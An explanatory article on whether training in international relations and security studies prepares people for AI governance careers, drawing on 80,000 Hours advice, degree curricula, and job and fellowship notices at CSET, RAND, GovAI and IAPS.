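# Does training in international relations and security studies prepare people for careers in AI governance?

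## The training, the jobs and the advice from 80,000 Hours

AI governance is the laws, policies, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. Some corporate compliance jobs are also called AI governance, but they are a different occupation. People often advise newcomers to train first in international relations (IR), the study of how states and international bodies deal with one another, or in security studies, which covers war, deterrence, intelligence, weapons and defence policy. The advice is based on a view of AI as a matter of great-power competition, the rivalry between the strongest states, here mainly the United States and China.

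Training in international relations and security studies prepares people for part of the work in AI governance. It fits best in US government and national security research, where much of the work concerns relations with rival states and export controls, which are government limits on supplying goods and technology, such as advanced chips, to other countries. It fits less well in jobs that depend on knowing domestic law or how AI systems work internally. In almost every job, people also need technical literacy, meaning enough knowledge of AI systems and hardware to read the research and question engineers, though they don't need to be able to build the systems.

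It is harder to say whether the degree improves anyone's odds of getting hired. A hiring notice can show that security studies graduates are eligible, but readers can't tell from it which applicants the employer then picks or whether the degree affected the choice.

### What the degree teaches

The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do as much good as possible through their work. Its *US policy master's degrees* explains why it most recommends Georgetown University's master's in security studies for technology and security policy in Washington. According to Georgetown's *Curriculum*, the programme takes a full-time student two years and consists of 36 credits, or twelve courses. All students begin with "Theory and Practice of Security" and "Strategy, Policy, and Military Operations". They also take four courses in a concentration, three in required areas (a world region,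 technology, and the economic instruments of national power), and three free electives. In their final semester, they take a three-hour written exam.

Students choose among six concentrations, two of which bear most directly on AI governance. According to Georgetown University's *Concentrations*, international security covers nuclear proliferation, lasting rivalries between states, alliances, diplomacy and international law. Arms control (negotiating and policing agreements by which states limit weapons or their use) and verification (how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it) fit naturally there. The technology and security concentration covers nuclear deterrence and theories of cyberwar, and includes practical classes in cybersecurity and data science.

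Georgetown does not name AI among the topics of any concentration. A course on energy or biotechnology satisfies its technology requirement, so a student can graduate without studying computing. A classmate who picks the technology concentration and matching electives could spend about two-thirds of the degree on technology, and the two diplomas would look alike. 80,000 Hours therefore tells applicants to judge a degree by its courses rather than its title, and to check for classes on AI, cybersecurity, export controls and US–China relations. It adds that IR degrees tend to be broader and more academic than security studies degrees, while public policy degrees usually require more economics and statistics.

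Much of the value of these degrees comes from practical skills and contacts rather than from subjects like deterrence theory. Students learn to write policy memos, find out how agencies and congressional committees work, and meet professors who also hold policy jobs. Many work or intern in Washington while they study. Tuition at the leading policy schools ranges from about $31,000 to $66,000 a year before financial aid.

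### The jobs

*How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, published by the charity 80,000 Hours in 2023, divides the field into six kinds of work: government, research, industry, advocacy, outside auditing, and international coordination.

Researchers work at think tanks and institutes. Three of these employers recur in career advice: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown, the much larger policy research organisation RAND, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their staff study such questions as how to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and how to govern compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run those systems. (Analysts often measure compute in the number of operations performed.)

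Government staff turn proposals into rules. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes how the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the chip export controls, the State Department handles AI diplomacy, and congressional staff write bills. Most federal posts require US citizenship. Some defence and intelligence posts also require a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information.

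Policy teams at AI companies model threats, write internal safety rules and deal with governments. International bodies also offer jobs. In 2023, 80,000 Hours called the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development the most prominent of these bodies in AI policy, and it expected AI treaties to follow at some point.

Security studies graduates are clearly suited to some of these jobs, especially those in the State and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies and the think tanks that serve them. Committee aides who draft consumer protection rules and auditors who test models for dangerous abilities rely mainly on other training.

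### How the advice changed

The oldest version is *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, presented it that June as newly launched. Brundage told readers to become familiar with many disciplines and expert in at least one. He included IR because political scientists had already studied comparable problems, such as nuclear arms races and international cyber-conflict. He also wrote that experts in security and intelligence studies were "currently underrepresented" in AI policy, but he gave no count, and a shortage in 2017 is weak evidence about the market nine years later. He told policy people to read roughly three AI papers a week and learn enough to talk competently with AI researchers. He thought people moving from AI into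 policy were an especially promising group because they were so rare.

*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an early 80,000 Hours career review that refers to hiring in December 2021, ranked the degrees. Machine learning came first, for anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science school. For everyone else, the review suggested law at Yale or Harvard, IR for those who wanted to do research, or strategic studies, which is closely related to security studies, for those who wanted to implement policy.

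The ranking of degrees became more even in 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023). The guide lists a master's in security studies, public policy or IR from one of the top six policy schools alongside an elite law degree and a machine learning master's from a top-ten department. It gives economics and cybersecurity a weaker "possibly". Master's degrees as a whole are well down its list of routes into the field, below a job at a leading AI company and a government fellowship, though the charity called the order highly uncertain. It argues for the degree mostly on the grounds of reputation, because people in Washington often have to judge strangers quickly and so rely on conventional credentials. That argument supports attending a famous school more than studying any particular subject, and it applies equally to a law degree.

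In its 2023 governance review, 80,000 Hours observed that most Washington jobs have no specific degree requirement, and that employers there often prize even a bachelor's degree in computer science. Its guide to master's degrees calls a graduate credential "often necessary". The two statements are compatible because think tanks and executive agencies care a good deal about whether an applicant has a graduate degree, and less about its subject.

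In its guide to master's degrees, 80,000 Hours accepts that people who expect dangerous AI soon have a reason to skip graduate school, especially a six-year doctorate. But it thinks this is rarely a decisive reason for someone who wants to work on AI policy to skip a policy master's. The charity gave more specific advice in *The US AI policy landscape*, from November 2025. For readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, it suggests a shorter or part-time master's instead of a law degree or doctorate, which favors a security studies master's over longer degrees. It also suggests congressional jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree, and this weakens the case for any graduate degree.

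The two newest reviews are undated, but both refer readers to the November 2025 article, so they date from November 2025 or later. The one on government work describes the midterm elections as still to come, which places it before November 2026. The one on research, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the foundation Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025.

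For research jobs, 80,000 Hours now says that no single background is necessary and calls prior research experience the "single most important qualification". It also values deep knowledge of a subject, such as the technical side of AI, administrative law, economic policy or biosecurity. IR is not among these examples, but security policy is listed later as a related field where a person can build a foundation. For government jobs, 80,000 Hours still finds policy master's degrees particularly useful, since they let people enter the bureaucracy at a higher level and senior posts often require them. But it rates work that proves knowledge of the technology as "often more valuable than a generic policy background". Someone who spent a security studies degree on chip supply chains and verification has more than a generic background, and the comparison doesn't show how that person would fare against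 an engineer.

So the charity's emphasis has moved from the subject and rank of a degree towards proof that a person can do research or understands the technology. Some of this shift may come from the charity now reviewing research and government careers separately, where its early review covered both. Since 2017 it has held that people in policy need to understand AI and that a respected graduate degree helps in Washington.

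### China expertise and the fellowships

80,000 Hours treats knowledge of China as a speciality with its own career review. Its 2023 governance review argued that the right person could do a great deal of good by building trust and coordination between the United States and China on AI. The early career review suggested research posts at Chinese think tanks and gave Helen Toner as an example of someone on this path. She moved to Beijing to learn about AI in China, then joined CSET at its founding. She had also worked at Open Philanthropy, CSET's early backer, so her case cannot show how much the China experience mattered on its own. 80,000 Hours also warns that many close friendships with foreign citizens, especially citizens of countries that Washington regards as hostile, can make a security clearance harder to get. Living in China to learn about it may therefore make it harder to get the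 government jobs where that knowledge is most wanted.

The lists of fellowships need checking before anyone plans around them. The charity's advice from 2017 through to the current research review includes the Presidential Management Fellowship, which took recent holders of advanced degrees into federal agencies. President Trump ordered an end to the programme in February 2025. This particularly affects IR and security studies graduates, because several of the alternatives favour technical people. In 2023 the charity described the American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowship as one for science doctorates and engineering master's graduates, and TechCongress as one for mid-career technology professionals. The charity was still recommending TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship in November 2025.

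### What the advice rests on

Most of the evidence for this advice comes from conversations. The original US policy article drew on talks with three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several others, according to 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. The charity acknowledged that it had collected no data to support the belief that graduates of elite law and policy schools rise faster, and that it could not verify officials' stories about their own influence. The guide to master's degrees draws on the experience of people working in Washington, background reading and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals.

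Four of the five schools most common among White House staffers in 2011 were in Washington, and 41% of mid-level and senior staffers under President Biden held Ivy League degrees. These figures cover only people who got in, not graduates of the same schools who applied and failed. A policy school in Washington also attracts students who already plan to work there, some of whom would have found jobs without the degree. The one direct report from a graduate suggests that the degree did not help, though it is only a single case. In a 2019 forum thread, *What type of Master's is best for AI policy work?*, someone who had studied public policy in London and joined the British civil service said that the degree had not given them access to any job they couldn't have got without it.

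There is also the matter of money. Coefficient Giving is the charity's main funder, and Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours* lists $6.6 million in general support in October 2024 alone. The foundation also pays for work at all three of the research employers:

- **CSET:** Open Philanthropy says that its January 2019 support "incubated" the centre, and it recommended a further $8 million. CSET has announced that an enlarged grant from its main funder took its total funding above $100 million over five years.
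- **RAND:** Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million in October 2023, part of which went to a technology policy training programme and a China research centre. A further $10 million followed in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).
- **GovAI:** Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists almost $3 million in general support in February 2025.

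The people overlap too. Jason Matheny, who led CSET in its early days, was running RAND when it received the 2023 gift and had discretion over how to spend the money. The people 80,000 Hours thanked for conversations and comments on its US policy article include Toner of CSET; Ben Garfinkel, later acting director of GovAI; and Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance.

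When the charity recommends a kind of training and one of these employers then asks for it, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected. The advisers may be passing on what the employers told them, which would make the advice a fairly good guide to CSET, RAND and GovAI but a poorer one to other employers. Shared funding doesn't prove that the foundation set anyone's hiring criteria, and the employers have other income. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant gave CSET $275,000 in October 2024, and RAND does contract research for federal agencies. Federal departments and congressional offices do not depend on the foundation for their budgets, so their hiring is a more independent check on the advice.

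## What CSET and RAND ask of applicants

CSET and RAND treat AI largely as a matter of national security, so they probably value training in IR or security studies more than most employers in AI governance do. Both accepted these degrees for nearly all the policy research posts they advertised between mid-2025 and late 2026. But they also accepted many other degrees, and they wanted research experience, some skill with data and knowledge of AI, which a degree in IR or security studies doesn't guarantee.

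### CSET's notices

CSET, part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, opened in 2019 and has 51 to 100 employees, according to 80,000 Hours' *Georgetown University, Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

The usual junior post in policy research at CSET is research analyst. CSET advertised several of these posts, with applications due by 6 July 2026, in frontier AI, military uses of AI, and cybersecurity, at $72,000 to $80,000 a year. It required a bachelor's degree in "a relevant field" but didn't specify which fields qualified. It also required at least two years of experience in research and policy analysis, including work with data, and familiarity with a statistical language or program such as Python, R or Stata.

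CSET hoped applicants would have at least one or two of three extra qualifications: a relevant master's degree, coursework in statistics or econometrics, and some knowledge of SQL, a language for querying databases. A master's in security studies provides one of these, but an economics graduate who knows SQL could have the other two without going to graduate school.

A Georgetown student who takes the practical data science classes in the technology concentration could meet the Python requirement, while a classmate who studies alliances and deterrence might not. The two years of experience may be harder to get for anyone who goes straight from college to a master's. Georgetown students have some help, since in October 2026 CSET was advertising research assistant jobs for the university's current master's students, on subjects such as how soldiers work with AI systems. That advantage comes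 more from being at Georgetown than from studying security, and CSET doesn't say whether student research counts towards the two years.

Knowledge of security matters more in the senior posts. CSET advertised a research fellowship on military and security applications of AI, at $100,000 to $120,000, for someone who understands how the US national security system is organised and what threats it faces. Georgetown's core courses cover much of this. The fellow must also understand machine learning papers and pick out what matters for policy, which the core courses don't teach. Applicants can qualify with a graduate degree or five years of relevant work. Julie George, a CSET fellow who works on military AI, has a doctorate in government with a focus on IR, though she also held research fellowships at Stanford and Harvard before CSET hired her.

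CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead* advertises a job leading its new frontier AI team. Applicants need a graduate degree in a relevant field, deep familiarity with frontier AI, and expertise in at least one of these areas: debates over AI safety and governance, hands-on work with large models, compute, and Chinese AI. A security studies graduate who specialised in China could therefore qualify without having trained a model, but would still have to be comfortable interpreting technical research. The pay is $100,000 to $130,000 for a research fellow and $160,000 to $190,000 for a senior fellow.

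CSET first advertised for someone to lead this work in October 2025, in *Research or Senior Fellow* (2025), with a deadline that November. It was still taking applications a year later. CSET may have struggled to find someone with both the technical knowledge and experience running a team, or it may have been in no hurry. A change of budget or plans could also have caused the delay.

CSET is stricter about quantitative training in its data team. Its 2025 job posting *Data Research Analyst* accepted any bachelor's degree but required at least a year's experience of SQL and Python and a sample of the applicant's code. The job paid $75,000 to $90,000 for someone with three to five years of experience, slightly more than research analysts earn. *Senior Data Science and Research Fellow*, for a job paying $170,000 to $175,000, requires at least an advanced degree in a quantitative field such as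 economics, mathematics or computer science. By contrast, *Director of Analysis, Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a posting for someone to run CSET's research programme, counted a graduate degree in public policy or political science as an advantage.

### Who works at CSET

CSET publishes its researchers' degrees, which gives some evidence of who it hires. In mid-October 2026, CSET's *CyberAI* listed seven people on the team that studies AI and cybersecurity. Four of the five counted here have a graduate degree in IR or security. Kyle Miller and Jessica Ji have master's degrees in security studies from Georgetown, Ali Crawford has a master's in national security and diplomacy, and Josh Goldstein has a doctorate in IR. The fifth, Kyle Crichton, has a doctorate in engineering and public policy and a master's in cybersecurity. Ji also has a computer science degree and used to be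 a software engineer.

The count leaves out Andrew Lohn and Colin Shea-Blymyer. Even if neither of them studied IR or security, four of the seven people did.

The pattern is similar among research analysts and senior research analysts across the centre. CSET's *Our Team* listed nine of them in July 2026, not counting data analysts. Excluding Mina Narayanan and Vikram Venkatram, five of the other seven have a degree in IR or security: Miller, Ji, Crawford, Kathleen Curlee and Lauren Kahn. Ji and Kahn also have degrees in computing. Luke Koslosky studied political science and Hanna Dohmen studied Europe and Asia, and neither profile mentions a master's degree.

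So CSET does hire people with this training, often for work on technical subjects. Miller and Dohmen, for example, wrote a September 2026 report on tracking AI chips with a third author. These examples, like the figures on White House staff, leave out the people who applied and failed, so they can't show that the degree gave anyone an edge. If most applicants to a centre in a school of foreign service have studied IR, most of its staff will have too, even if the people hiring them ignore what they studied. CSET also hired some of these people years ago, perhaps under looser requirements. When it sought a fellow for its cybersecurity team in 2023, it required coding only from applicants who wanted to do technical research.

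### RAND's notices

RAND, a nonprofit, does much of its AI work in the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST has more than 75 staff and took over the work of two older RAND centres in late 2025.

Unlike CSET, RAND usually names the degrees it will accept. In July 2025 it advertised for AI policy research residents, who are researchers on fixed terms, and listed eleven fields: IR, national security, China studies, computer science, cybersecurity, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, law, political science and public policy. RAND wanted people who knew about likely advances in AI and were expert in some of the centre's topics, but it would also take people with "an ability to rapidly develop those things". Its preferences included government experience, legal expertise, and research on China from primary sources.

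RAND was stricter the following April. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) listed degrees in public policy, economics, IR, political science, law "or similar", and named no technical subject. But it required "demonstrated technical literacy" in AI systems and computing infrastructure, so a promise to learn was no longer enough. None of the named degrees proves that literacy, so applicants had to show it some other way. The requirement may have been stricter because the resident would study how to secure AI systems and how well those systems can carry out cyberattacks.

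Two months later the requirement was looser again. RAND's notice for an *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist*, online in June 2026, lists 23 fields, including IR, security studies, philosophy and engineering physics. RAND required familiarity with where AI capabilities are heading, the catastrophic risks and the range of possible policies. It preferred but did not require knowledge of how developers build and secure AI systems. The three notices therefore don't show a steady rise in technical demands, which seem to depend on the job. Security studies graduates should read each notice for the work it describes.

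For the more technical posts, training in IR alone may not be enough, even when the listing accepts an IR degree. RAND's *Associate AI Security Resident* post accepts degrees in IR, political science and national security policy, but it also requires experience in software, hardware or security engineering, experience managing technical work, and proficiency in a programming language.

In November 2025, RAND was advertising for a technical AI policy research scientist to build models and forecasts about export controls, AI chips and AI capabilities. Despite the technical title, the twelve accepted fields included security studies, China studies and political science, and RAND was willing to take someone who could learn the technical material quickly.

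The table compares these posts for someone with a master's in security studies. The pay is for the lowest level on offer.

| Post | What the degree satisfies | What the applicant must still prove | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET research analyst, July 2026 | The degree requirement and one of three extras | Two years of research; a statistical language | $72,000–$80,000 |
| CSET research fellow, security applications | The degree requirement; most of the knowledge of US national security | Ability to digest machine learning papers; management experience | $100,000–$120,000 |
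| RAND AI policy research resident, July 2025 | The degree requirement | Three years of experience; knowledge of AI, or ability to gain it fast | $115,400–$167,300 |
| RAND technical AI policy research scientist, November 2025 | The degree requirement | Some AI-focused experience; knowledge of chips and data centres, or ability to gain it fast | $88,000–$102,300 |
| RAND AI policy resident, April 2026 | The degree requirement, as a field similar to IR | Three years of experience; technical literacy; research on AI or other new technology | $110,900–$152,500 |
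| RAND associate AI security resident, May 2026 | The degree requirement | Engineering and technical management experience; programming | $90,400–$134,400 |
| RAND AI policy research resident, June 2026 | The degree requirement | Three years of experience; knowledge of AI trends, risks and policy | $110,900–$152,500 |

Experience is a bigger obstacle than the subject of the degree. All three of RAND's policy resident posts require at least three years of relevant work from someone with a master's, and five from someone with only a bachelor's. Someone who has just finished a bachelor's or master's in security studies and has never had a policy job doesn't qualify for any of them. RAND sets no minimum number of years for people with a master's in the two technical posts, but security studies graduates would have to show the most knowledge of technology for those. A doctorate satisfies the three-year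 requirement, although it usually takes longer than a master's and three years of work combined.

When RAND advertised the July 2025 post, it said the same teams were also looking for a research associate. RAND also runs a fellowship for people from undergraduate to mid-career level, described in its *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. Fellows usually stay for six months but can renew for up to three years, and those in the United States receive between $40,000 and $200,000.

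Students can use their coursework to build some of the missing evidence of technical literacy. In April 2026 RAND accepted a master's thesis or a course paper as a writing sample, and in July 2025 it said even personal blog posts could show an interest in the centre's topics. CSET also accepts class papers. A thesis on how to detect smuggled chips therefore shows these employers much more technical literacy than one on Cold War alliances.

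### What became of the Geopolitics of AGI team

In 2025, the RAND team closest to an IR graduate's training was Geopolitics of AGI, one of the two teams that the July policy residents would mainly join. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. RAND does not list the team among CAST's current research areas, which include compute, energy, AI security, biological risks, and technology policy and governance.

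RAND still does this work, but has moved it into a separate body, the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which sits alongside CAST in the same division. The move seems to have happened in 2026, since RAND was still calling the work an "initiative" that February, when it published a webinar by Mitre and Predd (2026), *The Geopolitics of AGI*. Predd now directs the centre. Its researchers include strategists, economists, political scientists and technologists, and they have run hundreds of simulations in which officials and executives respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI.

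Emma Borden, the associate director, came from the Pentagon, where she held policy posts from 2021 to 2025, including one covering Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia, according to RAND's *Emma Borden*. Her career suggests that RAND values foreign and defence policy experience for this work, at least at senior level. The same division has centres for research on China and on US grand strategy, according to RAND's list of directors. IR and security studies graduates who look only at CAST's vacancies could therefore miss the parts of RAND that suit them best.

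### AI analysts and junior work

CAST is also trying to automate some of its own work. Its AI Analysts research project aims to build AI systems that "perform RAND CAST's research at machine speed and scale". RAND describes the project in a single sentence and gives no results or timetable.

If the project succeeds, it will affect junior researchers first. CSET expects every research analyst to conduct literature reviews, build datasets and follow developments in AI and security policy. RAND's policy residents also do literature reviews. AI systems can already do much of this work because the material is mostly text and data available online. They are less suited to other parts of the job, such as interviewing officials, attending events in Washington and briefing people who want to question the author.

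This may not reduce the number of junior jobs. RAND was still hiring people to write literature reviews in June 2026, and cheaper research could lead the centre to take on more projects. But if a centre needs one person to check five AI-written reviews instead of five people to write them, it has less reason to hire beginners. It would also want that person to know the subject well enough to spot mistakes, which favours applicants with experience.

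Beginners also learn by doing this work. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) urged the Department of the Air Force to plan for the possible loss of intelligence analysts' skills as it adopts AI, for instance by creating datasets for training analysts. Think tanks may need a similar plan if nobody spends their first two years reading and summarising papers.

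Students' safest response is probably to learn to use and check AI tools during their degree. Entry-level jobs calling for AI skills nearly doubled in a year, according to a CNBC report that CSET summarised in *Entry-level jobs calling for AI skills nearly doubled from a year ago* (2026), although the figure covers the whole job market, not just policy research. Skill at summarising literature, which policy degrees teach, is likely to count for less than it did, while the contacts students make in Washington should hold their value better.

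### Applicants who are not US citizens

A security degree is less useful to people who aren't US citizens, since they can't take most of the federal jobs it prepares them for and normally can't get a clearance. Think tanks are the obvious alternative, but CSET and RAND also limit foreign applicants, in different ways.

For the posts described here, CSET requires permission to work in the United States but not citizenship, so permanent residents can apply. It won't sponsor a specialty-occupation visa, the kind US employers commonly use to hire foreign graduates, so anyone who would need one from CSET can't apply, however good their degree. Foreign students who are allowed to work for a limited time after graduating may want to ask CSET whether that is enough before they pay for a degree in the hope of working there.

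RAND prefers policy residents who can get a US security clearance but doesn't insist on it. Job boards can give the wrong impression, so it helps to read the full notice. The board that carried the July 2025 notice labelled the post with a clearance used by the Department of Energy, but RAND wrote in the notice that a clearance was "preferred but not required". The preference could still decide between two equally good candidates.

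RAND said it would consider helping with a US visa only for the AI security resident, which is also the post that requires engineering experience and programming. Engineering skills may therefore give foreign applicants who need a visa an opportunity at RAND that a security studies degree does not.

RAND's fellowship is more restrictive than its staff jobs. Fellows must be able to obtain a US or UK security clearance, and they must either be citizens of one of those countries or have lived in the UK for at least twelve months. These conditions come from an AI-written listing, so applicants should confirm them with RAND. If they are correct, a French or Indian graduate living in London could be eligible, but the same person studying in Washington would not be.

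The degree can still be useful to foreigners who plan to stay in the United States long term. Those who become citizens can apply for federal jobs and usually for a clearance, and until then they can work in think tanks if they have work authorization. Those who expect to go home will have little use for much of what they learn about how Washington works, and a degree that covers AI policy in their own country may serve them better.

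## What GovAI looks for, and who enters through fellowships

Unlike CSET and RAND, GovAI doesn't require its researchers to have a degree. It chooses them through its own tests, and most of its research is on questions outside IR. Security studies graduates and people with long careers in national security can still get in, but an IR degree is uncommon among people GovAI and a similar institute have recently taken on.

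### How much of the research agenda is IR

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded GovAI at Yale in 2016. GovAI's *Team* list still shows the influence of his field. The board includes Jeffrey Ding, a political science professor, and Helen Toner, now CSET's interim executive director. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, studied physics, mathematics and philosophy before writing a doctoral thesis in IR at Oxford on how economic growth promotes international security.

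The research has spread well beyond political science. GovAI's *Research Scholar* notice for 2026 lists six areas:

- **Risk management:** how AI companies should decide what is safe to build and release.
- **Threat modelling:** how AI could help cause particular harms, and how likely they are.
- **Economics:** the effects of AI on jobs, competition and growth.
- **Geopolitics:** how states compete in AI and whether their strategies will work.
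- **Public policy:** what proposed regulations would do to frontier AI.
- **Technical governance:** how to test AI systems, and what role compute can play in governing them.

IR training is directly relevant to only one of the six areas, geopolitics. It also helps with the parts of threat modelling that involve terrorists and hostile states, and with technical governance work on how states could check one another's use of compute. It helps less with company risk management or labour markets. GovAI doesn't publish the number of researchers in each area, so geopolitics may not account for one-sixth of the jobs.

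Geopolitics was even less prominent in GovAI's work the year before. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes six main lines of research, none of them called geopolitics. Some of the work had a geopolitical side, however. Amelia Michael, for example, asked why American companies want to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and compared the costs of a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre there and in the United States. The totals were about the same, which suggests that the companies' interest has some other cause, such as subsidies. An IR graduate might well have thought of the question, but answering it took knowledge of construction and energy costs.

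Threat modelling calls for a similar mixture. Luca Righetti combined historical cases, forecasts and expert judgement to estimate how much AI could raise the risk of a biological attack by one person acting alone. In one scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused this way might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, though Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. Security studies courses teach the history of terrorism, but not the biology needed for this kind of work.

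IR may matter more in future. For 2026, GovAI planned to expand into how states use AI, including for military purposes.

### What a Research Scholar needs

Research Scholars spend a year at GovAI on projects they largely choose themselves. GovAI sets no educational requirement for the post and has hired people from computer science, political science, public policy, economics, history, philosophy and law. IR is usually a branch of political science, so it fits on that list. However, the list does not give the number hired from each field, which could be as low as one.

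Applicants need "some expertise in a domain that is relevant to AI governance", which could include deterrence or Chinese politics. They also need some familiarity with AI governance, evidence of excellent work, and a convincing account of how the year would help them have a large impact. Anyone who wants to work on a particular topic must show expertise in it. A security studies graduate can therefore show much more relevant expertise for a project on US-China rivalry than for one on testing AI models.

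GovAI says its most promising applicants typically have either a graduate degree or relevant professional experience, though it has hired people with less. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view, that research experience counts for more than any particular background.

GovAI is also more open than CSET or RAND to people who aren't American. It can sponsor visas in the UK, but for scholars in the United States it can do so only in exceptional cases. Scholars typically earn £75,000 to £95,000 in London and $100,000 to $150,000 in Washington.

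### What the selection tests can show

GovAI chooses scholars in four stages, and each gives it information that it couldn't get from a diploma.

The written application covers what someone has done and why they want the post, so it can separate two people with the same degree.

The next stage is an abstract reasoning test. Knowing about alliances or arms control is unlikely to help, so an IR graduate and an engineer start roughly level. The test could also lead GovAI to reject a good regional specialist who does badly on puzzles.

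Applicants who get through do a paid work test from home, and some teams set a second one. These tests are probably the closest GovAI comes to seeing how someone would do the job. A policy master's may help indirectly, because students practise writing short memos for officials.

The last stage consists of two interviews and reference checks. Interviewers can see how applicants respond when someone challenges their argument, and former managers can say whether an applicant finishes projects and takes criticism well. GovAI doesn't publish how much weight it gives to each stage.

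Contacts can help people reach the first stage. GovAI calls recommendations from its network "one of our best routes to strong candidates" and invites people to suggest names. A student who meets GovAI researchers while studying in Washington could benefit from this, whatever they are studying.

### The senior post and the Washington fellowship

Research Fellows are longer-term staff on two-year renewable contracts. GovAI's *Research Fellow* notice has no strict educational requirement either, but applicants need "established expertise" instead of some expertise, and usually several years of research or policy work. Those who reach the work test must write a detailed plan for their first two years. GovAI especially welcomes deep knowledge of areas such as technical governance, the design of safety measures for frontier AI, cybersecurity and US policy. IR isn't among these examples, although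 a specialist in US security policy could fit the last one.

The three-month fellowships are easier to qualify for. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open to promising undergraduates and has no specific requirements. GovAI names political science and China studies among the useful fields, along with public policy, engineering, computer science, economics, biosecurity, cybersecurity and risk management. Someone who studied China therefore has a relevant background, but so do many other applicants. Fellows receive $21,000 and must already have the right to work in the United States.

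GovAI also runs a London fellowship for people who don't want to do research. In its list of opportunities, GovAI says some of the most in-demand roles are in operations, communications, programme management and policy engagement. Someone who has organised talks between governments may have a better chance there than with a research proposal.

### The odds of getting a fellowship

GovAI says in a job advertisement, *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, that its full-time fellowship programme attracts nearly 20,000 applications and more than 100 participants a year. That is about one participant for every 200 applications, or 0.5%, across London and Washington combined.

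GovAI gives an acceptance rate of 0.2% in a passage about the Washington fellowships but doesn't explain the calculation. Washington has two cohorts a year of about 20 people each, and 40 places at 0.2% would mean 20,000 applications, roughly the total for the whole programme. GovAI may have divided the Washington places by all its applications, or the figure may come from a single very popular round. Either way, it would be a mistake to use 0.2% as the rate for the whole programme.

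Between 0.41% and 0.45% of applications to GovAI in 2025 led to a fellowship. GovAI counted 18,000 applications that year, up from 9,700 in 2024, and gives the number of fellows as 74 in one place and 81 in another. The larger number was a 125% increase on the year before, which implies 36 fellows in 2024 and a rate of about 0.37%. The odds didn't get worse when applications nearly doubled, because the number of places more than doubled.

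These rates are per application, and one person may send several. They are averages, so a well-prepared applicant has better odds than 1 in 200, though nobody outside GovAI can say how much better. For the Research Scholar post, GovAI says only that it supported 15 people in 2025 and hoped to support 18 to 20 in 2026.

GovAI reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but it doesn't break the figure down by degree.

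### Who got in

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI, national security and geopolitics, runs a similar three-month fellowship. Its subjects include chip export controls and verification, so it ought to suit IR graduates better than GovAI's does. According to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, IAPS mainly looks for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding what AI will lead to. It doesn't require technical expertise or policy experience, but applicants must show that they know its AI topics well. It expects to take up to 45 people.

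IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* gives short biographies of 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. The table sorts them by the subject of the highest degree each biography mentions, including degrees in progress. People count as mixed if they have degrees at the same level in different subject groups, or if it isn't clear which degree is highest. Jobs and minor subjects don't count.

For comparison, the table covers nine of the 15 Research Scholars on GovAI's staff list in November 2026. It leaves out Karthik Tadepalli, Jacob Charnock, Cheryl Wu, Tomás Aguirre, Zilan Qian and Arjun Ramani.

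| Subject of highest degree | IAPS fellows, 2026 | GovAI Research Scholars, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR or security studies | 1 | 1 |
| Technical or scientific | 9 | 4 |
| Law | 3 | 0 |
| Economics | 0 | 0 |
| Public policy or administration | 3 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 |
| Not stated or unclear | 8 | 1 |
| **Total** | **28** | **9** |

Of the 20 IAPS fellows whose degree subject is known, nine have technical degrees and only one, Ben Carroll, has an IR degree. Carroll works on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute. The GovAI numbers are too small to support strong conclusions, and the six missing scholars could change them a good deal, particularly the count of zero for economics.

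The IAPS count probably understates how many people studied IR. Four of the eight people without a clear subject are a retired army officer, a British diplomat, a former US diplomat and someone with more than 20 years in national security and foreign policy. People with careers like these may well have studied IR and left it out of a short biography. Two of the public policy students are at Yale, where the public policy master's belongs to the school of global affairs, according to a biography in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. If all eight people without a clear subject and both Yale students counted as IR, the total would be 11 out of 28, still a minority.

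Experience in security is much more common than a degree in it. At least ten of the 28 IAPS fellows have worked in the armed forces, diplomacy or national security, including seven of the ten senior fellows. Yvette Bourcicot, for instance, has a law degree and helped write the US Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. Fabio Garcia is a Marine Corps pilot who studied systems engineering.

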